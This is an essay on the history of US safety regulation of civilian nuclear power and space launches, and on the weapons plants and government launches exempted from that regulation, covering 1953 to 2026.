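Murray had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. At hearings that year Chet Holifield, a California congressman on the Joint Committee, said the United States would "not take second place in the contest." In 1956 he and Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee proposed that the AEC itself build six power reactors, each of a different design. Gore called the effort "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat."

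These men also wanted tighter safety rules. Murray was the only commissioner to support the Gore–Holifield bill and the only one to vote against the Fermi 1 permit. Holifield called on the president to have the permit rescinded, and he opposed the first version of the insurance bill because he thought it would encourage private companies to take "blind risks with human lives." Their positions were consistent because they wanted the government to build the first reactors, and Holifield wanted them on isolated sites. Politics also played a part, since they were Democrats who favored public power, as did the unions that challenged Fermi 1. Still, the people who talked most about a civilian race did not conclude that the country had to relax its safety rules to win it.

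Most of the government treated this race as less urgent than the one in weapons. The Senate passed the Gore–Holifield bill, but in July 1956 the House sent it back to committee by 203 to 191. President Eisenhower said privately that he would have vetoed it. His administration preferred to let private utilities develop nuclear power at their own pace, a choice it would almost certainly not have made for warheads. Mazuzan and Walker write that the country appeared to be at least a generation away from needing nuclear electricity.

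The early civilian industry's plans were also partly tied to weapons. In 1951 and 1952, most of the company groups that studied power reactors for the AEC proposed designs that would also make plutonium. Companies hoped to sell the plutonium to the government because their electricity would cost too much to compete on its own. The premise that civilian reactors lay outside the race therefore needs qualifying, although the contest officials described was not mainly military.

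### How licensing slowed down

Radiation dose limits were among the first rules to tighten after 1957, because fallout from nuclear weapons tests had made the public anxious about radiation and expert bodies had lowered their recommended limits. From 1961 the AEC held its licensees to an average of 5 rem a year for adult workers and 0.5 rem for individual members of the public. Local protests also helped stop two planned power stations, one in the middle of New York City and one near the San Andreas fault in California.

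The AEC was still willing to approve large, untried designs. In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant. Before the plant started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger units, although operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. According to the NRC's *History*, critics in the 1960s said the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, siting and the environment.

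Utilities had the opposite complaint. Walker reports that the average review of a construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. One executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. Part of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers, since the regulatory staff grew by about 50% over those years while its caseload grew by about 600%. Larger plants also raised harder safety questions. If a big reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel might melt through the containment building, the thick outer shell meant to hold in radioactivity, so safety depended on emergency pumps to flood the core.

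In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the water out of the core, and about 90% of it escaped through the break that had caused the leak. The model differed from a real reactor in several ways, so the result did not prove that the pumps would fail. AEC officials tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the Joint Committee, while they worked on a response. In June 1971 they announced interim standards that in some cases would force utilities to run their reactors at lower power and therefore sell less electricity.

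A month later a federal appeals court ruled on two reactors under construction at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland. The AEC had allowed its licensing boards to ignore most environmental effects unless someone at the hearing raised them. The court held that the National Environmental Policy Act required the AEC to weigh those effects itself. The AEC did not appeal, and had to redo its reviews of plants across the country. Licensing largely stopped for about a year and a half, by the usual estimate. In 1972 Congress allowed finished plants to operate on temporary licenses while they waited.

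The breakup of the AEC did not cause a comparable stop. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over the AEC's license applications and kept working on them. The main change was that its commissioners, unlike the AEC's, had no duty to promote nuclear power or make weapons.

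On March 28, 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted after a small equipment failure. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses while it worked out new requirements on operator training, emergency planning and small faults that can grow into severe accidents. It resumed licensing in February 1980, allowing low-power testing at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The first full-power license followed in August, 17 months after the accident, for a reactor at North Anna, Virginia.

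None of these delays appears to have slowed the production of plutonium or warheads. The government's production reactors needed no license, so a halt in licensing could not stop them. Plutonium output did fall, but the cuts began in 1964 because President Johnson judged that the country had more material than it needed. By 1971, only one of the nine reactors at Hanford was still running.

The environmental law that stalled civilian reactors after the Calvert Cliffs ruling also applied to weapons tests. In the autumn of 1971, opponents used it to challenge an underground test of a missile-defense warhead on Amchitka Island, Alaska. The Supreme Court refused by four votes to three to delay the test, and the AEC set off the warhead the same day, November 6, within four months of the ruling.

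### Why Congress accepted the rules

The record supports the claim that civilian rules did little to hinder the arms race, but it is much harder to show that politicians accepted the rules for that reason. In their accounts of the 1954 Act and the 1957 reforms, Mazuzan and Walker quote no legislator who supported licensing because weapons work was exempt, and Walker gives no such reason in his shorter history. The hearing transcripts may contain such a statement, but there is no direct evidence of that motive in these histories.

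There is better evidence that industry wanted rules. In 1954 Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that nuclear power would inevitably be among the most heavily regulated American industries, and that clear rules were the most important condition for its growth. Insurance executives who studied reactors in 1955 called strict safety standards "absolutely necessary" if private companies were to insure reactors. AEC officials also believed that a bad accident could set the industry back many years. Congress passed the 1957 reforms as part of a bargain over insurance that would have made sense even without an arms race.

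A similar wish for public confidence helps to explain the 1974 split. The NRC says that both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation. On its history blog, the NRC (2014) credits the change with giving the industry "credible oversight." Congress also had administrative reasons. The House of Representatives' conference report, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), gives the bill's purpose as "more efficient management" of the government's energy work.

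Timing is another explanation. The American stockpile grew from about 1,700 warheads in 1954 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and for most of that time reactor licensing was fairly quick and permissive. The long delays came in the 1970s, after the stockpile had peaked and during détente, when relations with the Soviet Union eased. Politicians may have tolerated stricter rules because the arms race felt less dangerous. Détente cannot explain why licensing existed, since Congress created it in 1954 and strengthened it in August 1957, when the rivalry was intense. But strict reactor rules and a rapid nuclear buildup coincided in few years of the Cold War, so the record is a weak test of whether a country can sustain both.

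The state also had little to lose from slower civilian licensing, because coal and oil could supply the electricity. This explanation is hard to separate from the argument about exempt weapons work, because a licensing delay would have been a military problem if power reactors had supplied the plutonium for warheads. The exemption may have helped keep the stakes low, even if nobody in Congress mentioned it.

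Officials' behavior when safety concerns came close to weapons work offers some indirect evidence. In November 1956, during the dispute over the Fermi 1 papers, Strauss resisted giving Congress the advisory committee's reports on two other reactors. He pointed out that weapons testing also affected public health, and worried that Congress might use the precedent to demand sensitive information about the tests. The AEC handed over the reports but insisted that this set no precedent. But Strauss's point was about secrecy, and the AEC had other reasons to protect internal advice.

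The dispute over fallout is more telling because it concerned safety directly. AEC officials acknowledged that fallout did some harm but defended the tests, partly because, according to Mazuzan and Walker, they were convinced that fallout was much less dangerous than falling behind the Soviet Union. At the same time, the AEC was tightening radiation limits for its licensees. The United States gave up atmospheric testing in 1963, but under a treaty that also bound the Soviet Union, whereas a domestic safety rule would have restrained only the United States.

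## Civilian and military space programs, 1958 to 2026

The United States assigned civilian and military space work to different agencies, but both kept using the same rockets and launch sites. The division followed the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. According to a history on the site American Spacecraft, American industry favored a military program because it already sold to the armed forces, while scientific bodies argued for research. The military implications made the debate urgent, but Congress put a civilian agency in charge of most of the work.

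### Who decided what was military

President Eisenhower signed the Space Act on July 29, 1958. Section 102(b), as reproduced in NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), makes a civilian agency responsible for the country's aeronautical and space activities. It leaves to the Defense Department any activity "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons development, military operations or national defense, including the necessary research. The law divides projects by purpose, so the same rocket could fall under either NASA or the Defense Department. Congress included missiles, along with aircraft and satellites, in its definition of the vehicles NASA would work on.

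Congress made the president responsible for applying this loose test. He assigned each major activity to an agency and decided which ones both agencies could pursue at once and whether a disputed project counted as a space activity. A council of up to nine members, including the secretary of defense and the chairman of the AEC, advised him. A Civilian-Military Liaison Committee handled routine business. If NASA and the Defense Department could not agree, either could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final.

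Eisenhower used this authority in August 1958 to give human spaceflight to NASA, while spy satellites stayed with the Defense Department and the CIA. In October 1959 he decided to move Wernher von Braun's rocket team from the Army to NASA, a year after the Army had refused to give it up. The president still decides which agency is responsible, but the council no longer exists. PocketLaw's *Congressional declaration of policy and purpose* notes that the current code omits the obsolete reference to it.

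The 1958 Act also let agencies give each other rockets and equipment without payment, and let the armed forces lend officers to NASA. NASA and the military each had to pass on any discovery of value to the other.

### Missiles as launchers

NASA needed that help, because most American rockets able to reach orbit in its first years came from missile programs. Alan Shepard flew in May 1961 on a modified Redstone, an Army missile, and John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962 on an Atlas, then one of the Air Force's main intercontinental missiles. The Gemini crews of 1965 and 1966 rode the Titan II, another intercontinental missile. The Thor missile became NASA's Delta launcher and also carried the Corona spy satellites. The main exceptions were the small Vanguard, which engineers developed from research rockets, and the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon and was far larger than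 any missile needed to be.

Both programs also used the Air Force's test range at Cape Canaveral, Florida. The Air Force tracked the rockets, and its range safety officer could destroy any that strayed toward people, including NASA's. NASA built its launch site for Moon missions on adjacent land but still relied on the range.

Space programs therefore differ from nuclear ones. The government could exempt a plutonium plant from safety rules by naming its owner, and the plant made nothing that a power company needed. The Atlas rocket was both a missile and a space launcher, so a safety rule on its design would have applied to the missile as well.

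### When civilian launches came under outside rules

No outside regulator licensed launches during the race to the Moon. NASA and the Air Force wrote the safety rules for their own launches, much as the AEC did for its weapons plants. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was binding, but it mainly covered weapons in orbit, liability and governments' responsibility for private activity, rather than launch safety.

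The Moon program weakens the space half of the claim that the United States regulated civilian technology while racing the Soviet Union. The program was civilian, but the politicians who funded it saw it as a central part of the race, and NASA regulated itself. When a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule on the launch pad in January 1967, NASA ran the inquiry. Congress responded by creating a safety panel that could only advise. NASA still flew no crew for the next 20 months while it redesigned the capsule, even though its end-of-decade deadline was approaching and no regulator required the pause. A government agency can evidently stop prestigious work for safety reasons during a race, although NASA had its own reason to fear a second fire.

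The government began licensing launches when private companies entered the business. In 1982 Space Services, a Houston firm, launched a small rocket from an island off Texas after seeking approval from several agencies, none of which was clearly in charge of private launches. The Commercial Space Launch Act of October 1984 gave that job to the Department of Transportation, which moved it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1995. The FAA's *The Star Power Behind a Commercial Space Launch License* dates the first licensed launch to 1989, the year the Berlin Wall fell. Binding launch rules therefore overlapped with the Cold War for only a few years.

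The central safety rule is a limit on expected casualties. For each way a flight might fail, the operator multiplies the probability of that failure (p) by the average number of people it would kill or seriously injure (c), then adds up the results:

E = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

The FAA requires E to be no more than 0.0001 for the public, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. Suppose a rocket has a 1% chance of breaking up over a coastal town, and a breakup there would cause 0.01 casualties on average. That risk alone reaches the limit, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The FAA took its original limit, 30 casualties per million launches, from the Air Force's ranges. Civilian launch safety thus began as a military practice, which helps explain why the armed forces had little reason to object to it.

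### The exemption for government launches

The 1984 Act did not cover the government's own launches. Ground Based Space Matters' *Unlicensed Government Launches* (2016), an article on a space law blog, quotes the current wording, under which the licensing chapter does not apply to a launch "the Government carries out for the Government." A launch is therefore exempt only if the payload belongs to the government and the government itself carries out the launch. If a company carries out the launch of a government satellite, it needs a license, whether the satellite is used to study weather or guide missiles.

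The exemption depends on who runs the flight, unlike the military carve-out in section 102(b), which depends on purpose. It is hard to apply because private companies build the rockets and supply most of the staff even for government missions. In 1990 NASA and the Department of Transportation disagreed over whether General Dynamics needed a license to launch CRRES, a NASA research satellite, on a rocket the company owned. NASA thought it did not, though General Dynamics obtained one. The Justice Department concluded that no license was necessary where the government was so heavily involved that it effectively directed or controlled the launch.

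To decide whether a launch needs a license, Ground Based Space Matters suggests asking whose employees sit at the consoles, who analyzes the trajectory and who can call off the launch. It describes the question as unsettled. The Space Shuttle was an easy case. It needed no license because NASA ran its flights for the government.

### The Shuttle as a shared vehicle

President Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972 as a reusable craft that would replace nearly all other American launchers. NASA needed the Air Force's political support and payloads, so it designed the Shuttle partly around military requirements. These included a 60-foot cargo bay and wings large enough for the craft to return to California after a single polar orbit. In 1981 President Reagan made the Shuttle the primary launcher for both military and civil government missions and directed agencies to move their satellites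 onto it as quickly as practical.

Edward Aldridge, the under secretary of the Air Force, soon argued that one accident could ground the whole Shuttle fleet and leave the military unable to launch its largest satellites. He wanted to keep buying expendable rockets, which fly once. NASA objected because the cost of each Shuttle flight depended on how many payloads the Shuttle could attract. Congress had intended in 1958 that the president would settle such disputes, and Reagan settled this one with a directive in February 1985. It let the Air Force buy ten large expendable rockets and fly about two a year from 1988. In return, the Defense Department had to commit to using at least a third of Shuttle flights over the next ten years.

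Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. No Shuttle mission, civilian or military, flew again until September 29, 1988, 32 months later. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that reliance on the Shuttle had put constant pressure on NASA to fly more often. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985, its best year, and was planning for 24 a year by 1990.

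The Shuttle grounding delayed military satellites. The Air Force had designed its first operational Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites to fly on the Shuttle. It moved them to a new expendable rocket, the Delta II, and launched the first in February 1989, about two years late. A military rocket failure also contributed to the delays. In April 1986 a Titan 34D, the Air Force's largest expendable rocket, exploded just after liftoff in California. It was the model's second failure in a row, and the Titan 34D did not fly again until October 1987. Separate military rockets could therefore also be out of service for 18 months, and 1986 was particularly dangerous because the Shuttle and the Titan 34D were grounded at the same time.

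The government then separated the programs again. The Air Force raised its order for the new large expendable rocket, the Titan IV, from 10 to 23. It also gave up a Shuttle launch complex at Vandenberg, California, that had cost more than $3 billion and never launched a Shuttle. Five of the first 13 Shuttle flights after the grounding were military missions, as NASA worked through payloads that could not easily move to other rockets. The last dedicated military mission flew in December 1992. Reagan also took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle in August 1986. This gave private launch companies a market, so there was now a commercial launch industry to regulate under the 1984 Act.

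NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, on February 1, 2003, and grounded the remaining Shuttles for almost 30 months. Work on the International Space Station slowed badly, but military satellites kept launching because the new arrangement had put them on other rockets.

Sharing a vehicle delayed the military and cost it money, and the government responded by dividing the work. But the Shuttle is weak evidence about regulation, because no civilian regulator ever had authority over it. Aldridge objected to dependence on one vehicle, and he would have objected even if the Air Force had owned the whole fleet.

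### Commercial rockets with military payloads

The division of the late 1980s did not last either. From 1995 the Defense Department bought launches from companies that also wanted commercial customers. According to *National Security Space Launch* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the department and NASA have together committed more than $48 billion to SpaceX and United Launch Alliance (ULA) since 2008. ULA is a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. In the round of contracts that began in 2020, the Air Force assigned 22 missions to SpaceX and 26 to ULA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

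The military gains from sharing rockets with commercial customers because their demand keeps the rockets in regular use. According to a study cited by GAO, putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit on a heavy rocket cost $11,600 in 2004 but only $1,500 by 2018. Most American commercial launches since 2023 have carried Starlink, SpaceX's own internet satellites. These launches take place mainly at Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg, where the Space Force, the military service now responsible for space, runs the ranges.

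SpaceX plans to rebuild the Vandenberg complex where the Air Force once planned to launch Shuttles, and to use it for Falcon rockets. The FAA's *Adoption of the Environmental Impact Statement and Record of Decision* (October 2025) relied on an Air Force-led study of the plan. SpaceX still needs an FAA license to operate there, even though the site is on a military base.

Whether a particular national-security launch needs a license depends on how the government buys and runs it. Two examples show both outcomes:

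- In November 2020 the FAA added insurance terms for NROL-108, a spy satellite mission, to SpaceX's license for the Falcon 9. The revision history in the FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2023) gives the amounts: $160 million of liability cover and $100 million for government property. The FAA evidently regarded SpaceX as the party carrying out that launch.
- In February 2026 a ULA Vulcan rocket carried surveillance satellites for the Space Force on a mission named USSF-87. The FAA said this was a government mission that needed no license, as Tribou, in *ULA Vulcan launch suffers fiery booster issue but makes it to space*, reported for the Orlando Sentinel.

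The same type of rocket can therefore fly under civilian rules on one launch and be exempt from them on another. The Falcon 9 license allows for this by covering ground work at Cape Canaveral only for flights "that require" an FAA license. The FAA can still learn of problems on exempt flights, because SpaceX must report any anomaly on an earlier Falcon 9 launch that could matter to public safety, and the wording does not limit this to licensed launches.

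### Three groundings and a military pause

On July 11, 2024, a Falcon 9 carrying Starlink satellites failed when its upper stage shut down early, and the FAA grounded the rocket. After a mishap on a licensed launch, the company typically leads the investigation and the FAA oversees it. Two weeks later the agency let flights resume while the investigation was still open, because it had found no danger to the public, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Falcon 9 Rocket Cleared for Return to Space, FAA says* (2024).

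The grounding seems to have had little effect on the military. Everstine and Machi reported in *Falcon 9 Probe Not Seen Affecting USSF Manifest Yet* that the Space Force did not yet expect delays. Erwin reported for SpaceNews that on July 17 General Stephen Whiting, head of U.S. Space Command, expressed full confidence in SpaceX's work with the FAA and other agencies. Whiting also stressed the need for at least two launch providers, much as Aldridge had in the 1980s. The Space Review judged that in the near term the grounding mattered most to NASA, because it threatened a cargo flight and a crew flight to the space station.

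The FAA grounded the Falcon 9 twice more that year. In late August a booster toppled over in flames while landing (ABC News, *FAA grounds SpaceX after rocket falls over in flames at landing*), and flights resumed within days. In September an upper stage came down outside its target zone after launching astronauts. SpaceX announced a halt before the FAA confirmed the grounding (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA confirms SpaceX Falcon 9 is grounded because of Crew-9 launch issue*, 2024). During that third grounding the FAA let a European asteroid probe launch because the rocket's upper stage would not return to Earth, and it cleared other flights on October 11. The three groundings lasted about a month in total. A spy satellite mission flew on a Falcon 9 on September 5, between the second and third groundings.

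No urgent military launch seems to have been waiting on a grounded rocket in 2024, so it is unknown whether the FAA and the military would have clashed over one. The FAA would have had no legal power to stop an exempt mission, so the Space Force could have launched anyway if it was willing to risk a satellite on a rocket that had just failed.

The Space Force's conduct in 2026 suggests that it would often have waited. On the USSF-87 flight, hot gas burned through the nozzle of one of the Vulcan's four solid boosters. The rocket still delivered its satellites, but the Space Force, to which the FAA had left any decision on grounding, stopped its Vulcan launches. Colonel Eric Zarybnisky, who manages the Space Force's access to space, said none would fly until engineers had solved the problem, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force pauses national security launches on Vulcan* (2026).

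This pause appears to have disrupted military plans more than the FAA's groundings did. Tribou reported that ULA had a backlog of 25 military and intelligence missions, some already three years late. The next launches at risk were to carry a communications satellite and a missile-warning satellite, according to Breaking Defense's *Vulcan grounding could impact multiple Space Force, NRO satellite launches* (2026). While the Vulcan investigation continued, Space Systems Command announced in *USSF prioritizes GPS III capability delivery timeline* that the Space Force was moving a GPS satellite to a Falcon 9.

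The FAA stops rockets to protect people on the ground, so it can clear a rocket that might still lose its cargo. The Space Force also needs its satellites, some of them very expensive, to reach orbit. The military can therefore be stricter than the civilian regulator about a rocket's reliability, and having a second type of rocket makes it easier to ground the first. It doesn't have the same reason to be strict about protecting wildlife or beachgoers near a launch site, because those rules reduce the time available for launches without making the rocket more reliable.

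### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The FAA's current launch rules, Part 450, took effect in March 2021, and companies had five years to move over from older licenses. According to the FAA, the Falcon 9, Atlas and Vulcan were all licensed under Part 450 by the deadline of March 9, 2026. One license can now cover several versions of a rocket, several kinds of mission and more than one launch site.

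President Trump had already told the transportation secretary to reconsider Part 450 in an August 2025 order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (White House, 2025). The order also directed the Defense Department, the Transportation Department and NASA to align their reviews of new spaceports while preserving the launch capacity that national security requires.

Several proposals followed in 2026:

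- In July the FAA proposed easing environmental reviews. The administration argued that the country had to win a new space race and that "red tape" was in the way, as Pawlyk (2026), in *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*, reported.
- In October it proposed five changes to licensing, including electronic applications and a single submission in place of three safety analyses. They appear in the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*.
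- In November it proposed three changes to how operators guard against accidents with several casualties. One would let a company show that a spent vehicle falling from orbit on its own would break into small enough pieces, instead of calculating casualties, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026).
- For December 7 the Transportation Department planned two more. One would exempt companies from ground safety requirements at commercial sites on government land if they use federal safety services that the FAA has already approved, as Novelly (2026), in *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*, reported.

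The November changes are small. Jspace News reports FAA estimates that the option for falling vehicles would save the applicant $5,777 and the agency $3,897 per application. Even if all 40 applications expected over five years used it, the total savings would be under $400,000. The Defense Department expects to spend about $17 billion on launches over a similar period, according to GAO. Easing environmental review could matter much more, because those reviews affect how many launches a site can support.

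Military need is part of the case for these changes. *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), a White House national security memorandum of August 20, tells agencies to favor commercial launch services and calls for ranges that can support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. It also gives the secretary of war, as the administration calls the defense secretary, 180 days to assess regulatory and other barriers to launching within 48 hours of need. Military planning therefore now covers civilian rules, as one might expect when the armed forces depend on companies that must follow them.

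The link between shared rockets and looser rules is far from proven. The 2025 order was mainly about commercial competition, and the administration has cut regulation in many industries with no military role. Novelly quotes Jan Hasselman, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, who sees a wider pattern of deregulating space. Companies must still hold licenses, and the casualty limit remains in place.

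The launch license also makes sharing rockets easier because it covers only flights and the preparations for them. A company can design and build a rocket without a license, and the military can buy the same rocket and run the launch itself without one. The military couldn't avoid a rule on how companies design or build rockets this way, because the company would already have followed the rule by the time the Space Force bought the rocket.

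## Safety in the exempt weapons plants, 1957 to 2026

Most nuclear weapons plants have never been subject to the licensing rules, whereas government rocket launches are exempt one flight at a time. Companies such as DuPont and Dow Chemical ran many of the plants under contract, first for the AEC and later for DOE.

### How self-regulation worked

The AEC's field offices checked whether contractors followed the safety requirements in their contracts and in the agency's manuals. DOE later did much the same through documents called DOE orders. Either agency could cut a contractor's fee or tell it to stop work, though stopping work would reduce the agency's own output.

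DiNunno (2002), who had worked on both sides of the division, describes the early system in *Regulation of Nuclear Safety of DOE Nuclear Facilities*. Congress let the AEC set safety requirements for its plants but did not at first oblige it to. The plants mostly used the safety practices of the chemical and oil companies that built and ran them. Civilian rules drew heavily on the same experience, so new government and commercial plants followed parallel requirements until the NRC opened in 1975 and practices began to diverge. For the first half of the Cold War, the exemption therefore probably affected technical standards less than it affected who enforced them and how much outsiders could see.

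### Two fires and a reactor accident

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire on their own in air, and on September 11, 1957, some ignited inside a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. The cabinet's plastic windows burned, and fans drew the flames into combustible exhaust filters. An explosion followed in the ducts, and smoke carried plutonium out of the stack. The AEC said little publicly about the release.

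On May 11, 1969, plutonium ignited in another Rocky Flats building, and the fire spread along a line of connected glove boxes. The plant had fitted them with combustible shielding to protect workers from radiation. Firefighters had to use water, although water near plutonium can set off a chain reaction. The fire caused tens of millions of dollars in damage and interrupted pit production for months. Outside scientists then tested the soil and found plutonium beyond the plant boundary. Most of it had come from leaking drums of oil, not the fire.

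On January 3, 1961, an accident at SL-1, an Army reactor in Idaho, killed three men. The crew was reconnecting the control rods after maintenance. One man lifted the central rod about 20 inches, when the job called for about four, and within a fraction of a second a surge of power destroyed the core. Nobody knows why he lifted it so far. The design allowed a single rod to cause the surge, and AEC investigators found that the reactor had kept running while its core and control system deteriorated. Designers afterward made sure that a reactor would stay shut down even with any one rod fully withdrawn.

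Licensed reactors also had accidents, including Fermi 1 and Three Mile Island, so the accidents at the weapons plants do not show that licensing would have made the plants safer. Of these accidents, the second Rocky Flats fire is the strongest evidence against self-regulation. Twelve years after the first fire, the plant still surrounded plutonium with flammable material, even though a fire threatened the output the AEC cared about most.

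Other evidence suggests that the plants operated safely. In 1987 the Senate Armed Services Committee quoted a National Academy of Sciences finding that the contractors had "excellent records of safe operation" at the production reactors, with no major reactor accidents. They also had far fewer injuries that caused lost workdays than American industry as a whole. But these figures leave out diseases that appear decades later. In 2000 Congress set up a compensation program for weapons workers with cancer and other illnesses, and it has since paid out more than $20 billion.

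### Waste that could wait

The plants did worse with waste, which could leak for years without interrupting production. Hanford stored the radioactive liquid left over from plutonium production in underground tanks. Noakes, in *Regulation and NRC Licensing of DOE Privatization Activities*, counts 177 tanks, holding about 55 million gallons. In 1973 one tank leaked about 115,000 gallons into the ground over roughly seven weeks. Workers recorded the falling level, but nobody acted on the readings. Dozens of Hanford's tanks have leaked or probably leaked.

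At Fernald, near Cincinnati, a plant that made uranium metal for the production reactors contaminated nearby wells. DOE knew by 1981 but did not tell residents until 1984. They sued the contractor, and in 1989 the government agreed to pay more than $70 million to settle the case.

DOE's recent financial statements list a liability of more than $500 billion for environmental cleanup, most of it from weapons work. Part of that liability comes from the technology and urgency of the 1940s, when no regulator had experience with such waste. But it is so large partly because the AEC and DOE put off treatment for decades, and nobody outside the agencies could force them to pay for it sooner.

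### The courts and the closures

The first binding outside rules came through environmental law. In 1983 DOE disclosed that the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which made warhead parts, had lost or could not account for about two million pounds of mercury. Two environmental groups sued under federal hazardous-waste law. DOE argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant. In April 1984 a federal judge ruled against DOE, and states began suing to enforce hazardous-waste rules at other weapons sites.

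The ruling counts against the claim that the United States exempted work critical to the arms race from binding rules. It applied to Y-12, an active weapons plant, when relations with the Soviet Union were tense, and it did not stop production. However, it covered chemical waste, not nuclear safety, and the law let the president exempt a federal site if the country's paramount interest required it.

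Nuclear safety problems did stop production. Like the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the N Reactor at Hanford had a graphite core and no full containment building. DOE shut down the N Reactor for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it for production. In August 1988, operators at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina kept trying to restart a reactor that was behaving in ways they could not explain. DOE halted the attempt, and by the end of that month none of the plant's reactors was running. That autumn, congressional investigators released a 1985 DuPont memorandum that listed 30 significant incidents at the plant's reactors, most of them unknown to the public.

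Savannah River made the country's tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of a warhead. Half of any stock of tritium decays every 12.3 years, so the share left after t years is:

share left = (1/2)^(t / 12.3)

The government had enough plutonium to stop making more, but warheads need fresh tritium regularly. DOE spent more than $1 billion repairing one Savannah River reactor, ran it briefly in 1992 and then abandoned it. Tritium production did not resume until 2003, in a civilian reactor. Because tritium decays, a stock left alone for the 15-year gap in production would have shrunk to about 43% of its original size. The United States avoided a shortage by reusing tritium from the thousands of warheads it was retiring.

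In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant to look for environmental crimes, and the Department of Energy suspended plutonium work there later that year. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The plant never made another plutonium pit, and the United States has not made them in large numbers since.

The exemption protected production from outside interference for about 30 years, but problems that built up during those years later shut down both the tritium reactors and the only large pit factory. A stricter regulator might have forced repairs earlier, with shorter stoppages during the buildup, though nobody can say how long those would have been. The closures also came as the Cold War was ending, which made it easier for the government to leave the plants shut. If the arms race had continued at its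 earlier pace, officials might have restarted them despite the risks, or the loss of tritium might have left the country with fewer warheads than it wanted.

### What Congress changed in 1988 and 1992

Congress passed two reforms in 1988. One amended the Price–Anderson Act, the nuclear insurance law that also protects DOE's contractors from the cost of an accident, to let DOE fine many contractors that broke its nuclear safety rules. DOE still wrote the rules and decided whether to enforce them.

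The other created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its own *Report to Congress on the Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998) describes the Board as a compromise between several proposals. It has five seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent, and these are its main powers:

- It reviews DOE's safety standards, the designs of new defense nuclear plants and the operation of existing ones.
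- It can investigate, hold public hearings, issue subpoenas and require DOE to report to it.
- It can send the energy secretary a formal recommendation. The secretary may reject it, in whole or in part, but must reply in writing.
- If it finds an imminent or severe threat to public health or safety, it must also send its recommendation to the president.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot license a plant, make a rule, impose a fine or order work to stop. It has no authority over naval reactors or the transport of nuclear explosives. The law still describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the defense plants (quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, by DOE official Sosson, 2026).

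Even so, DOE usually followed the Board's advice in the early years. By November 1998 the Board had issued 38 sets of recommendations, and no energy secretary had rejected one. DOE later rejected a 2019 recommendation on the tritium plant at Savannah River.

The third reform followed a Supreme Court decision in April 1992. Ohio had sued DOE over Fernald, and the Court held that the state could not collect fines for past violations because Congress had not clearly waived the federal government's immunity. In October Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which waived that immunity under the hazardous-waste law and so allowed states to fine weapons plants. The Act also required DOE to draw up plans for treating waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. But the Soviet Union had dissolved ten months earlier, so the Act does not show that Congress would have accepted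 the same burden during the arms race.

### The dispute over outside regulation

Some members of Congress wanted to go further, and a 1994 bill would have required NRC licenses for new DOE nuclear plants, including weapons plants. The bill never reached a vote, but Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, responded to it by appointing an advisory committee. In December 1995 the committee recommended that outside agencies regulate nearly all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear sites. Either the NRC or a strengthened Board would oversee the safety of the plants, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, would protect the workers.

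The committee argued mainly that a regulator with no production goals would give safety steady attention. It added that such a regulator would enforce the rules more reliably and that its independence would help build public trust. DOE endorsed the idea and chose the NRC as the regulator. As late as August 1998, the acting energy secretary wrote to the Board that DOE expected "clear benefits" from outside regulation if it handled the change carefully (Moler 1998).

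The Board opposed the plan, chiefly on national security grounds. It warned in its 1998 report that licensing would bring hearings, appeals and long delays, and that opponents of nuclear weapons would use them to obstruct the program. It cited a proposed uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana that had failed after several years of licensing proceedings. It also saw little point in one government agency fining another, since the money would come out of funds for safety work. DiNunno, who signed the report as a Board member, made the same argument in 2002. He wrote that opponents of the weapons program had sought to hamper it through regulation, and that the security mission was "difficult enough" without that burden.

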